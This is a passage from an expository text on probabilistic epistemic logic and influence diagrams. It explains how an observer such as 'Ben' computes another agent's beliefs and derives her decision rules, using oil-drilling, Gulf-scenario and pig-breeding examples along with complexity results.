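| Common cause | Ann's test ← oil → neighbour's test | when the oil is known |
| Common effect | oil → test ← faulty instrument | unless the test, or something that depends on it, is known |

If the laboratory charges more for a positive result, the bill is evidence about oil for someone who has not seen the result. It gives Ann no further evidence about oil because she has already seen the result.

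Independent causes can become dependent once their common effect is observed. Whether the instrument is faulty is independent of whether there is oil until Ann sees a positive test. If faulty instruments always give positive results, learning that hers was faulty lowers her probability for oil back to 0.3. The fault is therefore relevant to her belief about the oil, although it has no influence on whether the oil is there.

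Two variables are *d-separated*, given a set of known variables, if every path between them is blocked. They are then independent given those known variables, whatever numbers the tables contain. CreateNode searches for the smallest set of observed variables that, together with ψ, d-separates all the other observed variables from φ. Fast algorithms such as Shachter's Bayes-ball can do this.

In the Gulf scenario, Milch and Koller ask whether Iraq, before it decides whether to attack, is at least 80 per cent sure that American casualties would be high or medium. By then Iraq has observed five variables: the vaccine, the purchase, the start of work on the missile, the fire and the finished missile. Only the vaccine and the finished missile are relevant, so the table needs four rows instead of thirty-two.

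With the chosen numbers, Iraq has this belief only if the vaccine is ineffective and the missile is finished. The formula has a probability of 0.16, which rises to 0.8 if the analyst asserts that the vaccine is ineffective. This 0.8 is the analyst's probability that Iraq holds the belief, and it equals the threshold inside the formula only by coincidence. Once the vaccine is known to be ineffective, the belief depends only on the missile, so 0.8 is also the probability that Iraq finishes the missile in that case. At this stage, the network still relies on handwritten tables for Iraq's decisions.

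Milch and Koller implemented their algorithm but give no running times. For logics of knowledge without probabilities, van der Meyden's program removes the variables that cannot affect a formula before it checks whether the formula is true. In tests, this made the checking up to 10,000 times faster, depending on the example. One example is a protocol in which several cryptographers at dinner find out whether one of them has paid the bill, but not who. Each pair of neighbours shares a secret coin toss. All of them announce whether the two coins they can see match, except that a payer announces the opposite. An odd number of announced differences means that a cryptographer paid.

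### Why the answers are correct

Milch and Koller prove that the enlarged network gives every combination of values for the variables and indicator nodes the same probability as the PEL model does. They use induction on the formula, assuming that the nodes for its parts are correct and showing that the new node is then correct too.

CreateNode adds each new node below existing ones and never changes an existing table, so the earlier probabilities stay the same and only the new node's table needs checking. For atomic formulas, negation and disjunction, that table repeats the logic's truth rule.

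The truth rule evaluates a belief formula using the agent's local distribution, which is the common prior conditioned on the agent's cell. By the observation-set assumption, this cell consists of exactly the states that agree with the values the agent has observed, so conditioning on the cell is the same as conditioning on those values. CreateNode conditions on the values, using nodes for φ and ψ that are correct by assumption, so it compares the correct probability with r.

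To keep the proof short, Milch and Koller assume that all the observed variables are relevant. This hides a gap. Suppose Ann has also watched a coin land tails, and Ben wants to evaluate

BelCond{Ann, 1, ≥ 0.6}(Oil = yes | Coin = heads).

Ann has ruled out heads, so the condition has probability zero for her and the formula is false in PEL. But the coin is d-separated from the oil, so CreateNode, as described, drops the coin from the parents. It then computes the probability of oil given the test result and a hypothetical heads, and after a positive test it evaluates the formula as true. The fix is to also keep as parents any observed variables that are relevant to the condition. Unconditional beliefs are not affected, since their condition is always true.

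### What the calculation costs

CreateNode handles each subformula once, so the number of network queries grows only in proportion to the number of belief formulas, however deeply they are nested. But the time for a single belief formula grows exponentially with the number of relevant observations. Two yes-or-no observations need four rows, and twenty need about a million. The added nodes can also slow later queries, because they connect previously unconnected variables.

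Each query requires its own computation. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) describes a standard method called *variable elimination*. Suppose thirty yes-or-no variables form a chain and we want the probability of the last one. We combine the first two tables and sum over the first variable, which leaves a small table for the second. We repeat this until only the last variable remains. Each of the 29 steps takes four multiplications, and we never list the chain's roughly one billion states. In a densely connected network, however, the intermediate tables can become exponentially large.

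No method is likely to avoid listing every possible world in every case. *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning* (2012) notes that deciding whether a variable in a network has a given value with probability at least q is PP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in NP. Evaluating even the simplest kind of belief formula, a single belief of an agent who has observed nothing, requires solving this problem.

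Nesting belief statements can make them even harder to compute. In *Comparing State-Representations for DEL Model Checking*, Behnke, Gattinger and colleagues (2025) study compact models that, like PEL, describe what each agent knows by a set of observed variables. Checking a knowledge formula takes polynomial time when the model lists all its worlds, but is PSPACE-complete when the model is compact. PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory, but probably take exponential time. Part of the difference arises because running time is measured relative to the size of the input, and the list of worlds may be exponentially longer than the compact model.

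The proof expresses "for every" and "there is" as statements about what agents know. Suppose agent 1 sees every variable except p, and agent 2 sees every variable except q. Then "agent 1 knows φ" means that φ is true whatever the value of p, and "agent 2 considers φ possible" means that φ is true for at least one value of q. A nested formula can therefore state that for every p there is a q, and so on, alternating through further variables, such that some condition holds. Deciding whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

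The argument also applies to PEL. If all the variables are independent fair coins, an agent knows φ exactly when it gives φ probability 1, so PEL formulas can express the same puzzles. CreateNode would be slow on them, because each agent observes nearly everything and most of it may matter. The algorithm is useful for models such as the Gulf scenario, where only a few of an agent's observations matter to any one question.

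### Other ways of doing the calculation

Listing the worlds has advantages for small problems. *Implementation of Model Checking for EPL* (2013) documents Jan van Eijck's model checker, which stores every world explicitly. Each agent has a *lottery*, which assigns a positive number to every world. To get the agent's probabilities, the program takes the worlds that the agent cannot tell apart and rescales their numbers to add up to 1.

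In one of its examples, urn U contains one black and two white marbles, and urn V contains one of each. One agent secretly picks an urn, a second draws a marble from it and looks at it, and a third sees neither the urn nor the marble. If the third agent thinks both urns are equally likely, it assigns the four worlds probabilities of 1/6 (U, black), 1/3 (U, white), 1/4 (V, black) and 1/4 (V, white), so it gives black a probability of 5/12. The agent who picked the urn gives black a probability of 1/3 if it picked U and 1/2 if it picked V.

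Agents may have different lotteries, so the program does not need a common prior. It also accepts Fagin and Halpern's linear inequalities, which PEL drops. It treats impossible conditions in the opposite way from PEL. It defines "the probability of φ given ψ is q" as P(φ and ψ) = q × P(ψ), which is true for every q if ψ has probability zero.

Shirazi and Amir (2008) returned to compact models in *Factored Models for Probabilistic Modal Logic*, again using conditional independence to represent the probabilities without listing the states. One exact algorithm uses Bayesian network inference for a limited class of queries, and another uses variable elimination for any query. For very large models, they add an algorithm that draws random samples and computes how confident one can be in the answer.

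Sampling is particularly difficult to use for beliefs defined by thresholds. Ben gives Ann's belief a probability of 0.41, just above the threshold of 0.4. An estimate from a thousand samples has a standard error of about 0.016, so it could easily fall below the threshold. Nearly ten thousand samples are needed to make the gap of 0.01 equal to two standard errors. An error about an inner belief can also change the answer to any question about that belief.

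An observer who has many questions about the same model can instead do most of the computation in advance. In *Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting*, Liu and Belle (2026) propose compiling what an agent believes into a *circuit*, a data structure for computing the total probability of the worlds where a formula is true. Compiling may take exponential time, but the observer does it only once, and each later query takes polynomial time in the size of the circuit.

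Their method also evaluates nested beliefs from the inside out. Suppose a robot believes with probability 0.8 that it is holding object A and, independently, with probability 0.6 that it is holding object B. The formula "the robot believes with probability 0.48 that it is holding both" is then true, so the method replaces it with the constant True wherever it occurs inside a larger formula. This works because there is only one agent, whose probabilities are the same in every world. Ann's probabilities vary with the test result, so Ben needs a node for her belief.

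Liu and Belle's basic method also requires the basic propositions to be independent, but the presence of oil and the result of a test for it are not. They describe handling dependent propositions either by adding extra propositions that make the distribution factorise or by attaching conditional probabilities to the circuit, as earlier work did to encode Bayesian networks.

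## How does assuming rationality yield the agent's decision rule?

The oil example still lacks one factor, Ann's decision rule. Milch and Koller derive it by treating the agent as a decision analyst would treat a client. They draw the agent's problem as an influence diagram, find the best action in every situation the agent might face, and assume the agent takes it.

To give Ann a second decision, suppose the test is no longer free. She first decides whether to pay 5 for it, and then whether to drill. All the other numbers stay the same.

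### The parts of an influence diagram

| Node | Usual shape | Meaning of an arrow into it | In Ann's diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | oval | the variable's probabilities depend on the parent | oil, test, report |
| Decision | rectangle | the agent knows the parent's value when choosing | pay, drill |
| Utility | diamond | the amount of utility depends on the parent | fee, profit |

The *report* is what Ann sees, which is the test result if she paid for the test and "none" if she didn't. It needs its own node because an arrow from the test to the drilling decision would mean that she always sees the result. Shachter uses such a node, as do Jensen and Nielsen, but this approach gets clumsy when there are several tests. With two tests that can be done in either order, Jensen and Nielsen's version needs two decisions with three options each and two observation nodes with five values each.

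An arrow into a decision node means only that the agent will know the parent's value before deciding. Shachter warns against reading these arrows as a list of what the decision depends on, since a good decision also depends on probabilities and utilities elsewhere in the diagram. As in a Bayesian network, the arrows can't form a cycle, so an agent can never know the consequences of a choice before making it. In one of Shachter's examples, a patient may have a biopsy of her brain tissue before she chooses a treatment, but she can't know yet whether she will recover, because that depends on the treatment.

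The agent's total utility is the sum of the values of the utility nodes. If Ann pays for the test and strikes oil, she gets −5 + 60 = 55. If the utilities don't add up, a modeller can combine them in one node with more parents and a larger table. Jensen and Nielsen suggest that logarithms can turn products of utilities into sums, but this may change which action is best. For example, an even chance of 1 or 9 has an expected value of 5, so it is better than a certain 4. After taking logarithms, the certain 4 is better, because the average of log 1 and log 9 is log 3.

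The agent makes its decisions in a fixed order, and the standard diagram assumes *no forgetting*, which extends PEL's perfect recall to the agent's own earlier choices. Milch and Koller set the agent's observation set at each stage equal to the parents of the corresponding decision, so the same arrows determine both what the agent can base its choice on and the beliefs CreateNode assigns to it.

### Working backwards

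Whether the test is worth 5 depends on what Ann would do with the result. The standard method, *backward induction*, therefore starts at the end:

1. Take the last decision. For each combination of values that the agent might know by then, compute the expected utility of every action and record the best one.
2. Replace the decision with a chance node that always follows this rule.
3. Repeat with the decision before it, and so on back to the first.

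If Ann gives oil a probability of p, drilling has an expected utility of 60p − 40(1 − p) = 100p − 40. Not drilling gives 0, so she drills when p is above 0.4. If she paid the fee, she has lost it either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

| Report | Ann's probability for oil | Expected utility of drilling, before the fee | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | −10 | don't drill |
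| Positive | 0.66 | 25.9 | drill |
| Negative | 0.05 | −34.9 | don't drill |

At the first decision, if Ann doesn't pay, she gets no report, doesn't drill and ends up with 0. If she pays, she has a 0.41 chance of a positive report, which is worth 25.9, and a 0.59 chance of a negative one, after which she doesn't drill. Paying is therefore worth 10.6 on average, or 5.6 after the fee, so she pays.

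In general, the value of an early action d₁ is

V(d₁) = Σₒ P(o | d₁) × max EU(d₂ | d₁, o)

where o is what the agent observes before the second decision and the maximum is over the actions d₂ then available. The maximum comes inside the sum because Ann can respond differently to each report. If she had to commit herself before reading it, she could do no better than 0. For the same reason, as Shachter points out, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility, since the agent can always ignore it. He finds an upper limit for the price of any test by imagining a clairvoyant who reveals the truth. With a clairvoyant's help, Ann would drill exactly when there was oil, which is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18 to her. No test for oil on this plot can be worth more.

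Ann has two options for paying and eight possible drilling rules, each of which assigns an action to each of the three reports, so she has sixteen complete plans. Backward induction needed only four comparisons. But in long problems the table for the last decision can become enormous, because the no-forgetting assumption requires a row for every combination of what the agent has seen and done. Jensen and Nielsen give an example with four decisions in which the agent knows eleven variables by the last decision. If each variable has ten values, the table has 10¹¹ rows.

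Often some of the variables don't matter to the decision, and d-separation can identify many of them. In Jensen and Nielsen's poker game, a player deciding whether to call can disregard his two earlier hands, but not his last exchange of cards, because his opponent saw that exchange before she called.

### From the diagram to a Bayesian network

Once they have the decision rules, Milch and Koller delete the utility nodes and turn each decision node into a chance node with the same parents. Its table gives probability 1 to the action that the rule prescribes and 0 to all others. Ann's diagram becomes a network with the joint distribution

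P(oil) × P(test | oil) × P(pay) × P(report | test, pay) × P(drill | pay, report)

in which every factor now has a value. Ann always pays, so her report always matches the test, and she drills exactly when the test is positive. Of the four rules that Ben was considering at the outset, this leaves one. Before he has seen her do anything, he expects her to drill with probability 0.41.

CreateNode also works on this network, so belief formulas can now be about actions that the model predicts. For example, Bel{Ben, 1, ≥ 0.4}(Drill = yes) is true. In the Gulf scenario, derived rules replace the handwritten tables for Iraq's decisions about buying the anthrax, starting work on the missile, and attacking. With Milch and Koller's numbers, buying the anthrax would be irrational for Iraq unless it had found the vaccine to be ineffective.

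The network no longer contains any utilities, so if Ben wants to know what Ann would do at a higher oil price, he has to solve the diagram again.

### Setting the probabilities by hand

Researchers in the 1990s used Bayesian networks for *plan recognition*, the task of working out what people are trying to do from some of their actions. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, Charniak and Goldman (1991) built such networks from a knowledge base of facts and rules, then searched them for the most probable plans. In one of their examples, Jack packs a bag and goes to the airport. His actions fit a plan to bomb an aeroplane, but a trip has a far higher prior probability.

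Pynadath and Wellman (2013), in *Accounting for Context in Plan Recognition, with Application to Traffic Monitoring*, which first appeared in 1995, wanted such probabilities to reflect the agent's circumstances. Their network for drivers on a highway includes the car's lane, position and speed, the vehicles around it, and the exit and speed that the driver wants. A car blocking the road ahead makes overtaking more likely. Pynadath and Wellman describe a plan as the product of a rational agent's beliefs, preferences and capabilities, which is close to Milch and Koller's view. But the traffic network uses a table of probabilities for each manoeuvre instead of computing the driver's choice by maximising expected utility.

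*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes another such system, a derivative of which was released as the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97. Its networks infer what a spreadsheet user needs from signs such as a sudden pause, a search through several menus or an undone command. Experts assessed the probabilities that connect these signs with the user's goals and how fast a sign loses its relevance, sometimes as a half-life measured in later actions.

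In studies for the project, experts watched users' screens from another room and typed advice. They could identify users' goals but were typically uncertain about them. When the experts guessed wrong, users often tried the suggested features anyway, and the experts took this as confirmation.

Deriving the probabilities makes the model easier to update when the facts change. Suppose the laboratory switches to a cheaper test that comes out positive on 60 per cent of dry plots instead of 20. A positive result now raises the probability of oil only to 0.39, so Ann should no longer pay for the test or drill after a positive result. Ben only has to enter the new error rate and solve the diagram again. An expert who had written down that Ann drills after a positive result would have to notice that this no longer holds and revise the table.

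But the observer now needs the agent's utilities. Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy (2010), in *Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams*, consider utilities at least as hard to obtain as probabilities. One established interview protocol for probabilities can take up to half an hour per number. Handwritten tables can also describe behaviour that is difficult to derive from expected utility. For example, one of the clues Horvitz and colleagues relied on was a user wandering through the spreadsheet program's menus, which somebody who knew the program perfectly would have no reason to do.

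### What the observer takes for granted

The accuracy of the derived rule depends on the diagram. If Ben doesn't know that Ann can buy a test, he will conclude that she never drills. He also needs her utilities, although rough figures may be enough. If a dry well costs Ann between about 3.2 and 115.7, she will drill after a positive report and not after a negative one. Her decision to buy the test is more sensitive to the size of this loss, since she pays 5 for the test only if the loss is between about 12 and 80. She drills without testing if the loss is smaller, and neither tests nor drills if it is larger.

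The derived tables become part of the common prior. As Milch and Koller acknowledge, the method therefore treats the agent's utility function as common knowledge among all agents in the model, apart from any preference nodes.

Backward induction also assumes that the agent will act rationally later and knows that it will. Suppose Ann expects to drill regardless of the test report once she has hired a crew. Then the test is worthless to her and she shouldn't buy it, but in Ben's model she does.

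An agent who reasons badly may still follow the right rule. If Ann forgets how rare oil is, she might give oil a probability of 0.9 after a positive result and 0.1 after a negative one. Both figures are wrong, but they are on the correct sides of 0.4, so she drills in the same cases as before. Ben would then predict her drilling correctly but be wrong about her beliefs. An exactly right rule is much less plausible in a problem with 10¹¹ rows, which is one reason later models make good actions likely instead of certain.

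### Ties

Shachter notes that when two actions have the same expected utility, the choice between them can be arbitrary. This doesn't matter if Ann is using the diagram to decide what to do, because she can expect to do equally well either way, but it does matter if Ben is using it to model her.

Suppose Ann gets the test for free again, but oil is now worth 14 to her and a dry well costs her 27. After a positive result she is exactly indifferent, because 0.27 × 14 = 0.14 × 27. After a negative result she still doesn't drill. What Ben should make of her not drilling depends on how the model resolves the tie:

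| After a positive result, Ann … | Ben's probability for oil if she doesn't drill |
|---|---|
| always drills | 0.05 |
| never drills | 0.30 |
| drills half the time | 0.21 |

If the software picks the first of the tied actions on its list, Ben treats the list's order as part of how Ann decides and draws conclusions from it. *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (Lauritzen and Nilsson, 2001) allows rules that choose at random, so a modeller could use the last row of the table. But maximising expected utility gives no reason to prefer that row's probability of one half to any other.

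Exact ties are most likely when the modeller uses round numbers, or when the choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about. Near-ties are also a problem because a tiny error in Ann's utilities can reverse Ben's prediction. She never drills if oil is worth 13.9, but she drills after every positive result if it is worth 14.1.

### Agents who forget

Backward induction can begin with the last decision because the agent will remember everything it has seen and done by then, so its best action at that point doesn't depend on the rules it followed earlier. This is no longer true if the agent forgets.

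Suppose Ann puts a key into one of two drawers today. Tomorrow she will have forgotten which one, and she will have time to open only one. Finding the key in the left drawer is worth 10 to her, and finding it in the right drawer is worth 6 because that drawer sticks. Where she should look tomorrow depends on where she puts the key today, and vice versa. Using the left drawer both days is the best plan. But if she plans to use the right drawer both days, she can't do better by changing only where she puts the key or only where she looks.

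Lauritzen and Nilsson represent forgetful agents with *limited-memory influence diagrams*, in which the arrows into a decision show everything the agent knows at that point, and earlier observations may be missing. In PEL's terms, an agent's observation sets no longer have to grow from stage to stage. Milch and Koller's proof that CreateNode is correct doesn't use perfect recall, so the algorithm could evaluate forgetful agents' beliefs too, provided the observer can find their decision rules.

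To find the decision rules, Lauritzen and Nilsson start with some rule for every decision, then improve one rule at a time while holding the others fixed. They stop when a full round brings no improvement. The result may be only a *local maximum*, like the plan of always using the right drawer, so they advise starting with random choices. If Ann puts the key away at random, she does best to look in the left drawer, and if she looks there, she does best to put the key there too. For an ordinary influence diagram, a single round that starts from random choices and works backward from the last decision always finds a best plan.

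If both drawers are equally good, there are two best plans, and the observer can't tell from the diagram which one Ann follows. If she picks a drawer at random on both days, she will find the key only half the time, whereas choosing at random does no harm in an ordinary tie. Several people who work towards the same goal without sharing all their information can face the same difficulty, and Lauritzen and Nilsson's diagrams cover this case too.

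In *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon (2012) prove that finding the best plan for a forgetful agent is NP-hard, even if the graph is nearly a tree and each variable has only a few values. Khaled and Hansen (2013), in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*, propose an exact method that converts the diagram into a graph of possible decisions and searches that graph. Forgetting can also make a problem smaller. In the example with eleven variables, Jensen and Nielsen get an approximate solution by assuming that the agent remembers only one decision back. The last decision then depends on five variables, and its table shrinks from 10¹¹ rows to 100,000.

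Lauritzen and Nilsson's example is a fictitious pig breeder who sells a pig after four months, for 1,000 kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig for the disease, and the breeder may then have it injected for 100 kroner. The test detects the disease in 80 per cent of sick pigs and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of healthy ones. One version of the breeder keeps full records, while the other knows only the pig's age and the latest test result.

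| Month | Injects, with full records | Injects, knowing only the latest test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | never | never |
| 2 | if the first two tests were both positive | if the second test was positive |
| 3 | if the third test was positive, or the first two both were | if the third test was positive |
| Expected income | 729 kroner | 727 kroner |

For the forgetful breeder, random choices give 644 kroner. Improving the rules for months three, two and one in turn raises this to 667, 690 and 727, and a second round changes nothing. Comparing the possible plans confirms that the resulting one is the best.

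Keeping records is worth only 2 kroner per pig, but the two breeders act differently in the second month whenever the first test was negative and the second is positive, which on these numbers happens with about one pig in five. An observer who wrongly assumes that the forgetful breeder keeps records would have to explain the extra injections some other way, such as by supposing that the breeder expects more disease or loses more money on a sick pig.

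## What can an observer conclude from one action?

Once Ann's decision rule is in the network, Ben can use her action as evidence. If he sees her drill, he sets the drilling node to "yes" and computes new probabilities for both facts, such as whether there is oil, and belief formulas.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the test is free again and that Ann decides only whether to drill. What her choice tells Ben depends on what he already knows about her:

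| What Ben knows about Ann | She drills if there is oil | She drills if there is none | Ben's probability for oil if she drills | Ben's probability for oil if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has seen the test, and a dry well costs her 40 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.659 | 0.051 |
| She may not have seen the test | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.659 | 0.208 |
| She may hardly mind a dry well | 0.925 | 0.40 | 0.498 | 0.051 |

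Ben's starting probability is 0.3 in every row. If Ann might not have seen the test, he learns less when she doesn't drill, because she has one more possible reason not to. If she might not mind a dry well, he learns less when she does drill, because that is another possible reason for drilling.

### Ann has seen the test

Ann drills exactly when the test is positive, so by Bayes' rule

P(oil | drill) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.659.

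If she doesn't drill, Ben's probability of oil is 0.03 / 0.59 = 0.051. Either way, Ben now gives oil the same probability as Ann does, although he has never seen the test. The formula Bel{Ann, 1, ≥ 0.6}(Oil = yes) had a probability of 0.41 before she acted, and now has a probability of 1 if she drilled and 0 if she didn't.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each has a private signal with two possible values. The first person follows her signal, so everyone after her can infer it exactly from what she did.

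Two actions can't separate three signals, however. Suppose that Ann's laboratory reports a strong trace of oil, a weak trace or no trace:

| Result | Probability if there is oil | Probability if there is none | Ann's probability for oil | Ann's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong trace | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.84 | drill |
| Weak trace | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.46 | drill |
| No trace | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | don't drill |

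Seeing Ann drill still raises Ben's probability for oil to 0.659. Her own probability is either 0.84 or 0.46, and Ben's figure is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is given that she drilled. He is also much less sure what she thinks, and gives only a 0.52 probability that hers is at least 0.6. He would learn more if she had a finer choice, such as how much money to put into the well. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that when the possible actions form a continuum, even a small change in an agent's belief usually shifts its action a little.

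These inferences assume that Ann drills for profit. A game in Jern and Kemp (2011), *Capturing mental state reasoning with influence diagrams*, shows how much an assumption about the agent's goal contributes. A machine displays two different shapes out of a possible three, and a card may hide one or both of them from the player. She then picks a shape and scores points for each displayed shape that differs from hers. An observer sees all the shapes afterwards, but not the card, and has to work out which card she had.

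Suppose that her shape differs from both of the others. A player who can see both shapes always chooses a different one. If she chooses at random between equally good options, she does so half the time when she can see one shape and a third of the time when she can see neither. If the three cards were equally likely at first, the probability that she could see both shapes rises from 1/3 to 6/11. Jern and Kemp also tried a statistical method that looks for dependencies between the shapes without assuming that the player wants points. After one round, it still gives each card a probability of 1/3.

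Oil lease auctions provide some evidence that an informed company's action, or lack of one, carries information of this kind. *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information* (Hendricks and Porter, 1988) examines American auctions of offshore tracts next to tracts where companies had already found a deposit. The companies that owned the neighbouring tracts had drilled there and so knew more than outsiders. Their bidding decisions predicted a tract's profitability significantly better than the outsiders' decisions did. On average, outsiders made money on tracts where a neighbour had bid and lost money on the rest. A neighbour's failure to bid was therefore a sign that the tract was likely to be less profitable, but outsiders learned of it too late because the bids were sealed.

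### Ann may not have seen the test

Now suppose that there is only an even chance that the result reached Ann in time. Without it, she gives oil a probability of 0.3, which is below the 0.4 she needs, so she doesn't drill. If she does drill, Ben can still be certain that she saw a positive result. But if she doesn't, she may have seen a negative result or none at all:

P(oil | no drilling) = (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.03) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.59) = 0.165 / 0.795 = 0.208.

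The same calculation lowers the probability that she saw the test from 0.5 to 0.37.

Because an observation set is the same in every state, Milch and Koller represent this kind of doubt with two extra nodes:

- Observes{Ann, 1}(Test) is true if Ann has seen the test and false otherwise.
- ObservedValue{Ann, 1}(Test) equals the test result if she has seen it, and "unknown" if she hasn't.

Ann's observation set contains Observes and ObservedValue but not the test itself. Everyone knows that she knows both values, but Ben doesn't know what they are. ObservedValue has the same role as the report in the example where Ann could buy the test, except that chance, rather than her payment, determines whether she gets a result. The modeller can also let Observes depend on other variables, such as how busy the laboratory was, as long as they are not consequences of the test result.

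Whether Ben includes these nodes can change what he does next. Suppose he has the same utilities as Ann and owns a second plot on the same field, so either both plots have oil or neither does. He gets a positive result from a separate test with the same error rates. If he knows that Ann saw her test result and didn't drill, he must combine his positive result with her negative one. His probability of oil is then 0.19, and he shouldn't drill. If she may not have seen her result, his probability is 0.54, and he should drill.

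When Ben knows that Ann saw her test and didn't drill, he leaves his plot alone whatever his own test shows. A third owner who has watched them both learns nothing from Ben's inaction, since he would have done the same with either result. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an *information cascade*, in which an agent's best action is the same whatever its private information. In their model, even if each private signal is only slightly better than a coin toss, there is about a 75 per cent chance that a cascade has begun after two people have acted, and nearly half of these cascades lead to the wrong action.

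Inaction can have causes other than bad news or no news. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric information, information externalities, and efficiency*, model two companies that lease adjoining tracts. Each has a private seismic survey and can drill now or wait. Drilling at once is best only if the survey is good enough, so a company that sees its neighbour waiting concludes that the neighbour's survey was relatively poor. But a company with a fairly good survey may also wait, hoping that its neighbour will pay for the first well and show whether there is oil. If both wait, both become more pessimistic and may let their leases expire, even though the two surveys together would have justified a well.

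Hendricks and Kovenock cite figures for leases off Texas and Louisiana between 1954 and 1970. Companies let 308 of them, or 29 per cent of the sample, expire without drilling, after paying an average of 800,000 dollars for each. Hendricks and Kovenock take this as evidence that companies expected to learn, or did learn, from other companies' wells.

### Ann may hardly mind a dry well

In the last row of the first table, Ann has certainly seen the test, but there is a probability of 0.25 that a dry well would cost her only 2 instead of 40, perhaps because a partner has agreed to bear most of the loss. Ann knows which loss she faces, but Ben doesn't. If the loss is 2, she drills whenever she gives oil a probability above about 0.03. Even after a negative result she gives it 0.051, so she drills whatever the test shows.

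If Ben sees her drill, there are three possible explanations:

| Loss from a dry well | Test | Probability of this case | Part of it with oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | positive | 0.3075 | 0.2025 |
| 2 | positive | 0.1025 | 0.0675 |
| 2 | negative | 0.1475 | 0.0075 |
| Total | | 0.5575 | 0.2775 |

He divides by the total probability of drilling to get his new opinions:

- The probability of oil is 0.2775 / 0.5575 = 0.498, up from 0.3.
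- The probability that Ann's loss would be only 2 is 0.25 / 0.5575 = 0.448, up from 0.25.
- The probability that Ann gives oil at least 0.6 is 0.41 / 0.5575 = 0.735, up from 0.41.

Ann's drilling is a common effect of her loss and her test result, so information about one now changes Ben's opinion of the other. If he learns that her loss would be 40, his probability for oil rises to 0.659. If he learns that it would be 2, his probability for oil returns to 0.3, because she would have drilled whatever the test result. If a colleague tells him that Ann's probability for oil is at least 0.6, his probability for the small loss returns to 0.25, because she drills after a positive result whether her loss would be small or large.

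Ann's possible loss is a preference node. In Milch and Koller's construction, such a node is a parent of a utility node and belongs to all the agent's observation sets.

Milch and Koller decided against letting the loss be any number, with a continuous probability distribution, although that might seem more natural. A preference node has to be a parent of every decision node, and the standard algorithms for solving influence diagrams couldn't handle continuous variables as parents of decision nodes. An ordinary decision table would need infinitely many rows.

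Ann's rule changes only at losses of about 3.2 and 115.7. For a single decision, Ben can therefore use a node with one value for each of the three resulting ranges. If the ranges have the right probabilities, he will reach the same conclusions about oil as he would with a continuous distribution.

Choosing the values is harder when there are several decisions. If the test is free, Ann acts the same whether she would lose 10 or 40. If it costs 5, she drills without testing when she would lose 10, but buys the test when she would lose 40. A modeller who had grouped both losses under one value would then have to separate them, and would normally discover this only by solving the diagram.

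Later methods have loosened the restriction. *Hybrid Influence Diagrams Using Mixtures of Truncated Exponentials* (2012) reports that one earlier method for mixing discrete and continuous variables did not allow discrete chance variables to have continuous parents. This would exclude a yes-or-no drilling decision that has been converted to a chance node and depends on a continuous loss. The paper's own method represents both probabilities and utilities with a flexible family of exponential functions. *Solving Hybrid Influence Diagrams with Deterministic Variables* (2012) allows decisions to be continuous as well.

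Ann might also drill because she isn't maximising her own expected utility. *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (Gal and Pfeffer, 2014; first published in 2008) lets the observer be uncertain about which model an agent uses to decide. In the paper's example, a baseball manager may follow the experts' advice so that he can blame them if it goes wrong, or he may work out the best move himself.

Suppose Ann will certainly lose 40 if the well is dry but, with probability 0.25, follows an adviser who recommends drilling everywhere. The calculation is the same as before, so Ben again assigns a probability of 0.498 to oil, and he assigns 0.448 to Ann following the adviser. He can't tell from her action whether she is following an adviser or has a generous partner, but he needs to keep the two explanations separate to predict what she will do if the partner pulls out. Gal and Pfeffer make a similar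 complaint about *Bayesian games*, the economists' standard model of players with private information. These games put everything private about a player into a single variable, the player's *type*, which can hide whether two types act differently because of their beliefs or because of their preferences.

### From a visible sign to a hidden fact

An observer often sees only a trace of an action. In Milch and Koller's Gulf scenario, state A has private evidence about a fact V, and state B gives V a prior probability of 0.8. It is rational for A to take a first step only if its evidence shows that V is false, and a second step only after the first. The second step may produce a sign that B can see.

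If the watching state sees the sign, it can reason back through the whole chain. The sign is strong evidence of the further step, which would be irrational without the earlier one, which would itself be irrational unless V were false. Writing u for the watching state, Milch and Koller evaluate the formula

Bel{u, 2, ≥ 0.8}(V = true),

where stage 2 comes after u has looked for the sign. At stage 1, the corresponding formula is true in every state of the model. At stage 2, it is true exactly when the sign is absent, so its probability is simply the probability that there is no sign.

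This result depends very little on the exact numbers. The prior of 0.8 is the average of u's probabilities for V after seeing the sign and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each case is. Since seeing the sign lowers the probability below 0.8, not seeing it must raise the probability above 0.8. If the threshold were different from the prior, the result could depend on how strong the evidence is.

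The same thing happens on Ann's field if Ben can't see her rig but may notice its lights at night. Suppose that Ann has seen the test and loses 40 on a dry well, and that Ben notices the lights half the time when she drills. He then assigns oil a probability of 0.659 if he sees lights and 0.208 if he doesn't. These figures are the same as when Ann had an even chance of missing the test, because in both cases Ben sees evidence of a positive result only half the time.

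Ben's prior probability that there is *no* oil is 0.7, and his probability stays at or above 0.7 exactly when he sees no lights. If there is oil, the chance of this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, because the test may miss the oil or Ben may miss the lights. For Milch and Koller's watching state, the chance of still believing V when V is false depends on the prior, the other state's decisions and how often the sign appears.

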